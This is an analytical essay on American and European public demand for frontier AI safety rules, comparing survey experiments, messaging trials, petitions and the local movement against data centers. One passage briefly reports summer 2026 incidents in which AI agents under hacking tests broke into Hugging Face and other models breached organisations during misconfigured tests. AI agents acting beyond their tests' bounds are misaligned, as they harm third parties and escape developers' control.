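A May 2024 experiment on media framing with about 3,000 Americans produced a similar pattern. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the harm AI might do to jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, the article worsened their expectations of AI by 0.80 points and raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. An article about AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulation. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the people left in the other groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

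In both experiments, bad news about AI moved beliefs by about 14% of the scale's length and support for regulation by about 3%. Many of the people it worried may have already wanted regulation. Beliefs about harm may also be only one reason for wanting rules, and a short text may not change the values that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found to be better predictors of support.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that every version of the text made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. This fits Friedman's idea of radical ignorance, since people seem to have discovered something they didn't know. Somin would probably ask how many went on to read more, which a single survey cannot show.

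One might expect information about a person's own job to have a larger effect. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Trying the technology seems to have a different effect, perhaps because people feel helped when they use AI themselves but threatened when they watch it do their job. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, those who tried generative AI liked it more and felt no more at risk, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy.

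*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who read news about technology's effect on jobs with a placebo group. The news had a modest effect on average, but a strong one among people who knew more about technology. This fits poorly with the ignorance view, which implies that the effect should be largest among those who knew least. People may need some knowledge to see why a news story about AI matters. If so, a public campaign would mostly influence people who already follow the subject.

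None of these experiments was about frontier safety rules.

### Warnings about extinction

Critics say that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, each with a short introduction. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

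The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The experiments showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would probably have looked significant by chance before correction.

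This finding is somewhat reassuring for people who campaign on extinction, but participants gave ratings rather than rankings, so it does not show whether the headlines changed their priorities. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about AI policy, signing a petition and the importance of other social issues. These questions come closer to measuring demand for rules, but the article reports results only for beliefs about AI's risks and benefits.

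People can also believe in a catastrophic risk without worrying much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Fewer than 10% worried a lot, so at least 12% must have thought extinction at least moderately likely without worrying a lot. A message that convinces people of the risk may therefore not make them worry much about it.

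### Expert statements and deliberation

The best-known expert warning is the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, in which leading scientists and heads of AI companies said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that online searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely rare despite the publicity. Searches are a crude measure, though, because someone can read the statement in a newspaper and agree with it without looking anything up.

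Telling people that experts agree may persuade them. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial uses of AI. The research draws on the gateway belief model, according to which hearing that scientists agree changes people's beliefs about what scientists think, then their views on the issue, and then their views on what should be done. Campaigners would find it hard to do the same for extinction risk because experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about it in public. An honest campaigner can only say that many experts are worried, which may be less persuasive than a consensus.

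A headline also gives people little information, much less than they get in a deliberative poll. The organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held one on generative AI with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It dealt with how chatbots should behave, so it provides little evidence about demand for frontier safety rules.

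A deliberative poll on audits or testing would be a good way to find out what voters would want if they understood the subject, but it would not reliably predict what they will do. The organisers spare participants most of the effort of becoming informed, the obstacle Downs described, but almost everyone else still faces it. Participants may also care more about AI after a weekend discussing it than they will a month later.

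### The dispute over what to tell people

People who want stricter rules disagree about which risks to emphasise. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously but advise campaigners not to lead with it. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Losing a job or seeing a child become attached to a chatbot is much easier to imagine.

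The team tested this advice in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. On average, messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst on average. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

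This method is good at ranking messages, but without a control group it cannot show that any of them works, for example by getting people to sign a petition. The focus groups also give reason for caution about jobs, the top theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The results also depend on how well the team wrote each message. Each theme had only three messages, and one about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction.

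A British trial provides stronger evidence. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran it after proposing message experiments in Britain and the United States in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to each other, not percentages of people willing to act. Extinction did worst in both tests, but the harm that did best differed, so advice to talk about "everyday harms" doesn't tell a campaigner which ones to emphasize.

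The choice may also be less stark than the dispute suggests. In the American test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Frontier safety rules are meant partly to prevent AI from helping someone build such a weapon. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from real news reports. People may therefore respond to a catastrophe that has not happened yet, as long as they can picture a victim.

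The extinction message might persuade politicians even if it fails with the public. ControlAI, a campaign group that speaks openly about extinction, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians have more reason than voters to study an unfamiliar risk because their decisions can affect it. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and in September 2026 the British government's plans still did not include a frontier AI bill.

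A stronger argument for the extinction message is that it leads people to ask for the right rules. Congress could satisfy voters who worry about jobs or children's chatbots without requiring any audits. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a more prominent issue and so create demand for broader measures. There is a little evidence that worry spreads this way. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative texts about energy use also lowered people's view of AI's impact on humanity by about 10 points. But a more negative general attitude is very different from support for testing models before release.

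FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) instead recommends avoiding stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI transparently and for the public good. This advice applies to warnings about both job loss and extinction, because people who think a harm will happen whatever the government does have little reason to demand a law.

Some advocates of everyday messages also claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, attributing the figures to the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The claim is doubtful because Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's own survey among polls in which this concern held steady at around 60%. The foundation surveyed people only in June 2025, so any two-year fall must come from a comparison with an earlier poll, perhaps one with different wording.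 Even if concern did fall, that would not show that extinction warnings caused the fall.

### From opinion to action

Petitions are one of the few ways researchers have been able to compare what people say with what they do. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation. When the survey offered them a link to the petition on Change.org, about 3% of the sample signed. That is about one in 14 of those who said they would, although signing was free and took little time. The collective-action view predicts this kind of gap, but some people may have said yes only because it was the agreeable answer.

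In Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Having just read about AI's harms may have raised that share, but so may the ease of signing or the petition's specific demand. The trial compared the effects of reading about different harms, so it does not show how many participants would have signed without reading anything. Participants who felt angry were more likely to act, and no other emotion predicted action, but people already inclined to act may have been quicker to anger.

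People who sign a petition about AI may not vote on the issue. Borwein and colleagues (2024), cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that automation and AI do not increase support for candidates who want to protect workers the way offshoring does. If the same is true of frontier risks, a campaign could make people worry about AI without changing how they vote.

The most useful experiment would inform some voters about frontier AI, then ask all participants to rank AI against issues such as prices, health care and immigration, both immediately and a few weeks later. If AI rose from tenth place to third among the informed voters and stayed there, that would be much better evidence that ignorance keeps demand weak than another small increase in support for regulation.

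### The incidents of summer 2026

Events can inform people too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Safety campaigners, who had warned for years that AI systems might act outside their developers' control, could now cite real cases.

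The incidents do not seem to have made many more people fear for humanity. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of Americans thought AI could endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. But this is a rough test, because other events in the 14 months between the polls may have pushed opinion in the opposite direction. The poll could also have missed a modest effect. Suppose a third of Americans heard about the incidents, and a fifth of the people in that group who had not already seen AI as a danger to humankind changed their minds. The share would have risen by only about 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

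The result also does not measure salience. If the incidents had made half of the 62% care twice as much about the danger, the figure would still have been 62%.

Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is a better test of salience. Its technology category stayed at 1% or less both before and after the incidents, so they did not make AI the top concern for many people. They could still have moved AI from tenth place to fourth among people's concerns, which the question would not detect.

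A break-in at Hugging Face may have taught the general public little, because most people had probably never heard of the company and could not easily picture a victim. People reacted differently to earlier news of suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until the press reported on these suicides in late August 2025.

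## Why data centers mobilise voters more than frontier safety rules do

In an autumn 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of American voters opposed AI data centers in their communities, and about as many said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. But opponents of data centers packed town meetings, gathered signatures and removed a mayor, while supporters of frontier safety rules did much less.

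The two preferences were about equally common among the same voters, in the same year and about the same industry, so a lack of support can't explain why data centers mobilised voters more. The comparison is imperfect because "guardrails" are vaguer than a building, and because a town can stop a data center by refusing a permit, while frontier safety rules need a new law. Still, each explanation of weak demand should account for the difference in mobilisation.

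### How opinion turned

Three pollsters have each asked about local data centers more than once. Their questions differ, so comparing each pollster's results over time is safer than comparing one pollster with another.

| Pollster | What people were asked about | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A data center near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
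| Quinnipiac | An AI data center in their community | 65% (March 2026) | Nearly 75% (autumn 2026) |
| Annenberg | New data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

When Heatmap, a news site about climate and energy, first asked voters about having a data center near their home, they were almost evenly split, with 44% in support. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than six in ten were strongly opposed, and that even among Republicans opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points. Charles Franklin, who has run the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin for 15 years, told Pluribus News that no other issue in its polling had moved so fast.

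Annenberg's figures are lower partly because 25% of its respondents chose a middle option, neither supporting nor opposing a data center. In June 2026 Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found much less hostility, with 38% willing to support a data center near their home and 34% opposed, KFGO reports. Yet 49% of the same respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one. Some people apparently want a pause without objecting to a data center nearby.

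The Politico/Public First polls also found milder views. In an early one, most voters were indifferent or mildly positive (E&E News's *The tech industry’s political maze on AI data centers*). By July 2026, 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. Pew asked about effects rather than support. In January 2026, 38% of adults thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% mostly good, while more people saw benefits than harm for local jobs (Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*).

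### What opponents of data centers did

The number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reports. In the same three months, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Many of these may have been delays, because Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, found only 88 cancellations since 2021. They also found more than 50 counties with bans, almost all temporary.

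State governments came under pressure too. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month data center moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project that one town had already approved. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers for up to a year.

In November, voters favoured limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), though Reason counted one fewer. Five of the measures were complete bans and 12 were partial ones. Many of the others were modest. Some applied only to facilities above 25 megawatts or lasted only 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center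 Resistance, an opposition group, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that volunteers defeated better-funded opponents.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, a year after they approved a Meta data center (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). This is a clear case of effective demand, because the commissioners would probably have kept their seats if they had voted differently. Politicians elsewhere changed position before voters could punish them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the epicenter of AI development, but by August 2026 he wanted to restrict rural data centers and end their tax breaks, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.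 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had courted data centers for years before he imposed new restrictions on them.

### What people have done for frontier safety rules

Online petitions have attracted the most people. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and more than 30,000 people signed it. More than 100,000 signed its October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. But the signers came from many countries, and signing took a few seconds.

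Opponents of a data center zone in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 24,053 signatures, of which officials accepted 21,029 (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The opponents had to collect them from registered voters in a county of about 300,000 people before a deadline. The number submitted equals about 8% of the county's population, and the same share of all Americans would be about 27 million people.

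Protests for AI safety have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, a membership group that wants to halt the development of more powerful models. That was before AI became a major campaign issue, so turnout may be different now.

Employees of AI companies have also organised, most notably through the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Politicians may take them seriously because they know the technology and risk their careers by speaking out, but there are far too few of them to threaten anyone's seat. The movement for frontier safety rules also has money, as Irreplaceable's seven-figure campaign suggests. Its supporters include rich donors and experts but few volunteers, whereas local campaigns against data centers have many volunteers and little money.

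### What neighbours gain by organising

Kelly Harrison, a 29-year-old from Conshohocken, Pennsylvania, has been attending council meetings to oppose a data center. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of her concerns were selfish, because she expected noise and a fall in her home's value. Olson's theory predicts that people with a private stake like hers will organise first.

To see how much the private stake matters, suppose a data center would lower the value of a woman's home by $20,000, and that 100 residents at a council meeting together raise the chance of a refusal by 10 percentage points. If they all contribute equally, her attendance is worth $20 to her. In the earlier example, a supporter who gave $100 to a national campaign for frontier safety rules gained a tenth of a cent. These figures are invented, but the difference is so large that it would probably remain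 with more realistic ones. Since $20 may not make up for a long evening at a council meeting, she is more likely to go if she also cares a little about her neighbours.

To mobilise, people also need a decision they can influence. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban on data centers in Texas and Michigan, yet 12 Michigan counties had banned them and only one Texas county had. Texas counties have little power over land use, which may be the main reason. If so, many Texans who want a ban have no local official who can impose one. People who want AI companies audited are in a similar position, because their town council can't order an audit.

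The Ohio campaign against data centers shows that organising is harder on a larger scale. Opponents won in all 18 Ohio communities that WOWO counted, but a statewide ban needed 413,487 valid signatures in about three months and failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. The organisers may have had too little time, and they are trying again for 2027.

The local victories may make the next attempt easier. A statewide coalition of lawyers and volunteers helped towns draft their measures, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), so each town did not have to write its own without help. Frontier safety campaigners could share a model bill with state legislators in the same way, but they would still have to persuade a legislature to pass it.

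The collective-action view explains opposition over electricity bills less well than opposition over noise or land use. The Union of Concerned Scientists, cited by NationofChange, identified $4.3 billion of grid connections for data centers across seven states, and utilities recovered more than 95% of that from all their customers. Tens of millions of people share that cost, so it comes to less than $100 each. Olson would expect most of them to do nothing. Yet when Quinnipiac gave data center opponents a list of three reasons in March 2026, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise (Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026)).

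People don't always know which of their reasons matters most, though. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, expected effects on local quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor, including electricity prices, in predicting support for data centers. This fits the collective-action view better, since neighbours bear most of the noise and traffic. But "quality of life" is vague, and some respondents may have said a data center would make life worse because they already disliked the idea.

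### What people can see

Voters can easily see a data center, and they get an electricity bill every month. In Downs's terms, the information cost of both is close to zero. Voters get no comparable regular information about how much risk an untested AI model adds to their lives.

This supports the information view, as does Pew's finding that people who had heard more about data centers were more critical of them. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*). However, people who already dislike data centers may read more about them.

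The data center movement suggests that voters can act on an issue without understanding it. In the survey by Clark and colleagues, about 10% of respondents supported both a ban that would cover their county and a data center there. Geoff Doyle, a New York resident quoted by NationofChange, blamed data centers for a utility bill that rose from about $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. Data centers may well have contributed, but summer air conditioning may have too. People like him had noticed a harm and found something to blame, which was enough to get them involved. If frontier AI caused a harm that was as easy to notice, voters might demand rules without learning how companies test their models.

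New information about electricity prices also can't fully explain the timing. In the Salata Institute's survey, 66% of people already expected a data center to raise prices, yet average support was nearly neutral (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1). Many people therefore turned against data centers after most of the public had accepted the main argument against them. Bills may have risen further, or developers may have proposed more sites. News that other towns had blocked projects may also have persuaded people that protest works and encouraged more of them to join in.

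### Whether voters waited for their parties

Opposition to data centers grew while leaders of both parties were still courting the industry. Heatmap found about half of voters opposed in February 2026 and seven in ten in May. Abbott and Shapiro changed course later, but Trump never did, and in late August he was still saying that he would want a data center if he were a mayor or governor (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). Even so, 55% of Republicans in Quinnipiac's autumn poll opposed a data center in their community.

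A few politicians moved early. In November 2025 the Democrats Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after calling for data centers to pay more towards the electricity grid (Goldman 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*). They may have helped turn opinion in their own states, but they are much less likely to have caused a national swing that included Republicans. Neither made stopping construction her main demand.

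Opponents of data centers could often bypass political parties by lobbying a council or putting a question on the ballot. Supporters of frontier safety rules mostly can't, since the United States has no national referendum. Californians could propose such rules for their state, but they would need more than 500,000 signatures to get a new law onto the ballot. Most people who want frontier safety rules can act only by voting for a candidate, so they depend more on the parties to offer a choice.

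### Whether data centers stand in for AI

Many observers think people oppose data centers because they are uneasy about AI itself. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that people can do little about decisions inside technology companies but can fight a data center because it needs local permits. If this is right, there may be more active demand for AI rules than there seems to be, because people are expressing it by opposing data centers.

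The Milltown poll, which supporters of this reading often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 8% of opponents in the poll knew of a data center near their home, but people usually organise to stop a data center before it is built, and those who live far from one may still pay for it through their electricity bills. The figure also means little unless we know how many data center supporters live near one.

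Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people judge data centers differently from other large projects. The Salata Institute's survey found that people judged them in much the same way, liking them less than car factories and warehouses but more than petrochemical plants. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data center by what they think of the AI industry (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026)). Both could be right, because the Salata survey took place in November 2025, before most of the swing in opinion, and the Virginia research began in June 2026.

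The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* provides some of the best evidence against the theory that opposition to data centers is a stand-in for fear of AI. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, but expectations of AI and demand for regulation did not change significantly, so growing fear of AI can't explain the rise. People who were already uneasy about AI could still have begun to direct that unease at data centers, but then people who are less worried about AI should be less opposed to them. Among people who never used AI, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users, yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%.

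Individuals' views of AI and of data centers may still be linked, since CBS News found that people with a more negative view of AI were more opposed to data centers nearby. Heavy users may be optimistic about AI in general but still worry about their jobs or privacy. The most likely explanation is that unease about AI makes some people more willing to oppose a data center, and the local drawbacks give them a reason to attend public meetings about it.

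### Whether the energy carries over

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a poll in which fewer voters would keep out a local data center if it came with safety guardrails. The institute infers that opposition depends less on the buildings than on the rules. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the same question, because only 47% of all voters chose the data center with guardrails over keeping it out. They probably come from a question that offered only data centers with or without guardrails, so respondents couldn't refuse both. Some people may also have assumed that "guardrails" would limit noise or water use.

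Existing organisations are a more promising route. An organiser for Black Voters Matter told the news outlet Capital B that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door in northern Florida. A group already knocking on doors could add frontier safety to its demands with little extra effort, but its members might not support it. Angela Huffman, who helped organise opponents in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI, only the way the industry had treated local communities.

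Companies could also satisfy many opponents without accepting any frontier safety rules. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed a pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. If people mainly object to higher bills, opposition should fall where companies keep that promise. If opposition stays high even there, unease about AI is a more likely cause.

An experiment could test the stand-in theory more directly. Researchers could describe the same building to all respondents, with the same noise, power use and water use, and randomly vary whether its occupant would be a bank, an AI company, or an AI company subject to outside audits. More opposition to the AI company than to the bank would show that people care about AI itself. If audits removed most of that difference, frontier safety rules would be part of what people want. Each respondent should see only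 one version, so that the contrast doesn't suggest an answer.

To find out whether people who fought a data center would also campaign for frontier safety rules, researchers could follow them after the project ends. They could compare towns that fought a data center with similar towns that developers considered but did not choose, and count how many people in each later gave time or money to a campaign for such rules.

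## What happens when politicians campaign on AI

Voters can fight a data center on their own, but most need a politician's help to get frontier safety rules. A politician who campaigns on AI might raise demand for such rules or put people off. Battiston and colleagues tested how people respond to political messages about AI in a survey experiment, and in 2026 American candidates tried their own messages on voters.

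### Speeches by an invented politician

The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024 in the United States, Germany and Italy, as part of the survey in which few people knew how chatbots work. Only about 12% of the control group came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Even so, two-thirds thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

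The researchers randomly assigned about 8,100 of the 11,418 participants to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician with no name or party, while the control group read nothing. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so most of them probably understood it.

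All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, ticked any of nine policies they liked, and could offer to sign one of three petitions. Each petition had the same message as one of the speeches. The petitions were real, and the survey ended with a Change.org link to the chosen one. The table shows each speech's effect compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
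|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech was fairly persuasive, given that it was only three paragraphs long and by a stranger. On net, it won over almost a fifth of the people who would not otherwise have wanted politicians to intervene. Its effect was largest in Italy (10.8 points) and too small in Germany (2.7 points) to distinguish from chance.

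People who wanted politicians to act disagreed about what they should do. Among the 95% of participants who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for constraints on big technology companies by 2.5 points, and the optimistic speech raised it by 2.4. A warning about AI should raise support more than praise does, so perhaps reading anything about AI makes people tick more boxes. The constraints were breaking up monopolies and regulating AI and social media to protect privacy, which are very different from frontier safety rules.

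About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, though, they could easily have missed an effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3. Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government in the meantime could also have affected the answers. Most likely, the effect of one speech wears off quickly, and candidates repeat their messages for months because they expect this.

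### Who stopped signing

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. This summarizes the totals fairly but doesn't show which petitions lost support.

The optimistic speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, which asked for workers to be protected from AI, by 2.3 points. Some people had probably become less worried and saw less reason to ask for protection. This looks more like successful persuasion than disgust with politics. The balanced speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition, which asked the government to promote AI, by 3.4 points. It had no significant effect on the pessimistic petition, which fell by 1.4 points, or on the balanced petition, which also asked for workers to be protected and rose by 1.3. A politician who wanted workers protected would therefore have lost almost no signatures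 by giving the balanced speech.

The pessimistic speech is the closest of the three to a campaign for AI safety rules, and it did not discourage people from acting. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 3.3, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Participants over 65 responded more strongly, becoming 6.7 points more willing to sign something and 7.7 points more willing to sign the pessimistic petition. The researchers looked at a dozen subgroups, and one or two would probably show an effect by chance, but the 7.7-point estimate is about four times its standard error. Older people also vote at higher rates than the young, so politicians have good reason to care about them.

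The falls in willingness were significant only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered it by about 5 points. Both effects roughly doubled among participants who made few mistakes on the questions about the speech. But the control group had no speech to answer questions about, so this compares careful readers with the whole control group, and careful readers may differ in other ways.

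These results all measure what people said they would do, and few of those who offered to sign a petition did (320 people in all). The researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the speeches, so there is no evidence that any speech changed the number of real signatures. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so 88% asked for workers to be protected. In the control group, only about three-quarters of those who offered to sign chose one of those two petitions, so people who wanted protection were apparently more likely to do what they had said.

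### Whether parties are right to stay quiet

Battiston and colleagues examined party leaders' Facebook posts and the parties' most recent election programmes in all three countries, and found very little about AI. They think saying little was probably the correct strategy. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, they argue, but the speeches brought people closer together, because the optimistic one mostly affected pessimists and the pessimistic one mostly affected optimists. Warnings about AI also did not increase support for the remedies that established parties usually offer, such as better unemployment benefits. Nobody knows yet which workers will lose, so parties cannot tell which ones to appeal to.

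This is a plausible explanation of how parties behaved in 2024, but the experiment is weak evidence that they were right. Parties want votes, and the researchers did not measure whether any speech made people more likely to vote for the speaker. Signing a petition is a poor substitute for that measure, because someone who doesn't bother with petitions may still prefer the candidate who promised to protect her job.

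Moderate public opinion is also not necessarily bad for a party. A populist may need an angry minority, but a large party could benefit from a message that wins over people who initially disagreed. The pessimistic speech won over such people, at least on concern about job losses.

The experiment left out most of what happens in a campaign, since the politician had no party, record or opponent. In a real election, a rival would reply that the rules would cost jobs or help China, and some voters would distrust the message because of who gave it. These omissions could make the measured effects too large or too small.

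The speeches were also about jobs. When AI replaces workers, some people gain and others lose, and much of the researchers' argument depends on parties not knowing who they will be. A catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, so a party that campaigns on frontier safety has less need to know who would lose. But voters find job losses easier to imagine than catastrophes, and a speech about testing models for dangerous abilities might have moved them less.

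Finally, the fieldwork took place before data centers became a national controversy and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if parties were right to stay quiet about AI in October 2024, they may not have been right to do so two years later. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, came out in March 2026, when several candidates had already started talking about AI.

### Blaming machines and blaming foreigners

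*Who can assert ownership over automation?*, a study of candidates by Borwein and colleagues, gives some of the best reasons to expect little from a campaign about AI. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, promises to protect workers from automation or AI were less effective than promises to protect them from immigration or offshoring (the transfer of jobs to other countries).

The worker loses her job in either case, so the size of the harm can't explain the difference. The reason may be that offshoring gives voters somebody to blame. A company chose to close the factory, and workers abroad got the jobs. Many people see automation as progress that nobody chose and no government can stop.

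If that is right, candidates could make AI a more effective campaign issue by blaming particular people. Several did so in 2026. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, attacked "a handful of oligarchs" for opposing AI regulation. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI might cause human extinction. Voters can have an opinion about billionaires without knowing anything about AI models. The disadvantage for safety campaigners is that anger at billionaires can lead to a wealth tax as easily as to independent testing of AI models.

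### Polls about hypothetical candidates

In late September 2026, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Tim Malloy, who analysed the poll, paraphrased the question for WSHU as a choice between a candidate who wants guardrails and would slow AI down a bit, and one who is "more go, go, go".

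Other figures in the same poll show why a candidate shouldn't expect a landslide from this result. For the House of Representatives, 51% of voters favoured the Democrats and 39% the Republicans. Since 71% and 39% add up to 110%, at least 10% of voters, or at least a quarter of the Republicans' supporters, must have preferred a candidate who supports guardrails and intended to vote Republican anyway. Some of them may have had a local Republican who wanted guardrails, but many were presumably planning to vote for a party whose president had opposed most regulation.

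These people answered sincerely, but they had only one piece of information about each candidate. In a real election they also know the candidates' parties and their positions on abortion, taxes and immigration, and they weigh AI against all of those. Many of the 71% would have voted for the Democrat anyway, so their preference for guardrails wins her no extra votes. The choice was also one-sided, at least in Malloy's paraphrase. Few politicians would say they want AI to go, go, go, and a candidate who said she wanted to beat China while keeping children safe would have been harder to reject.

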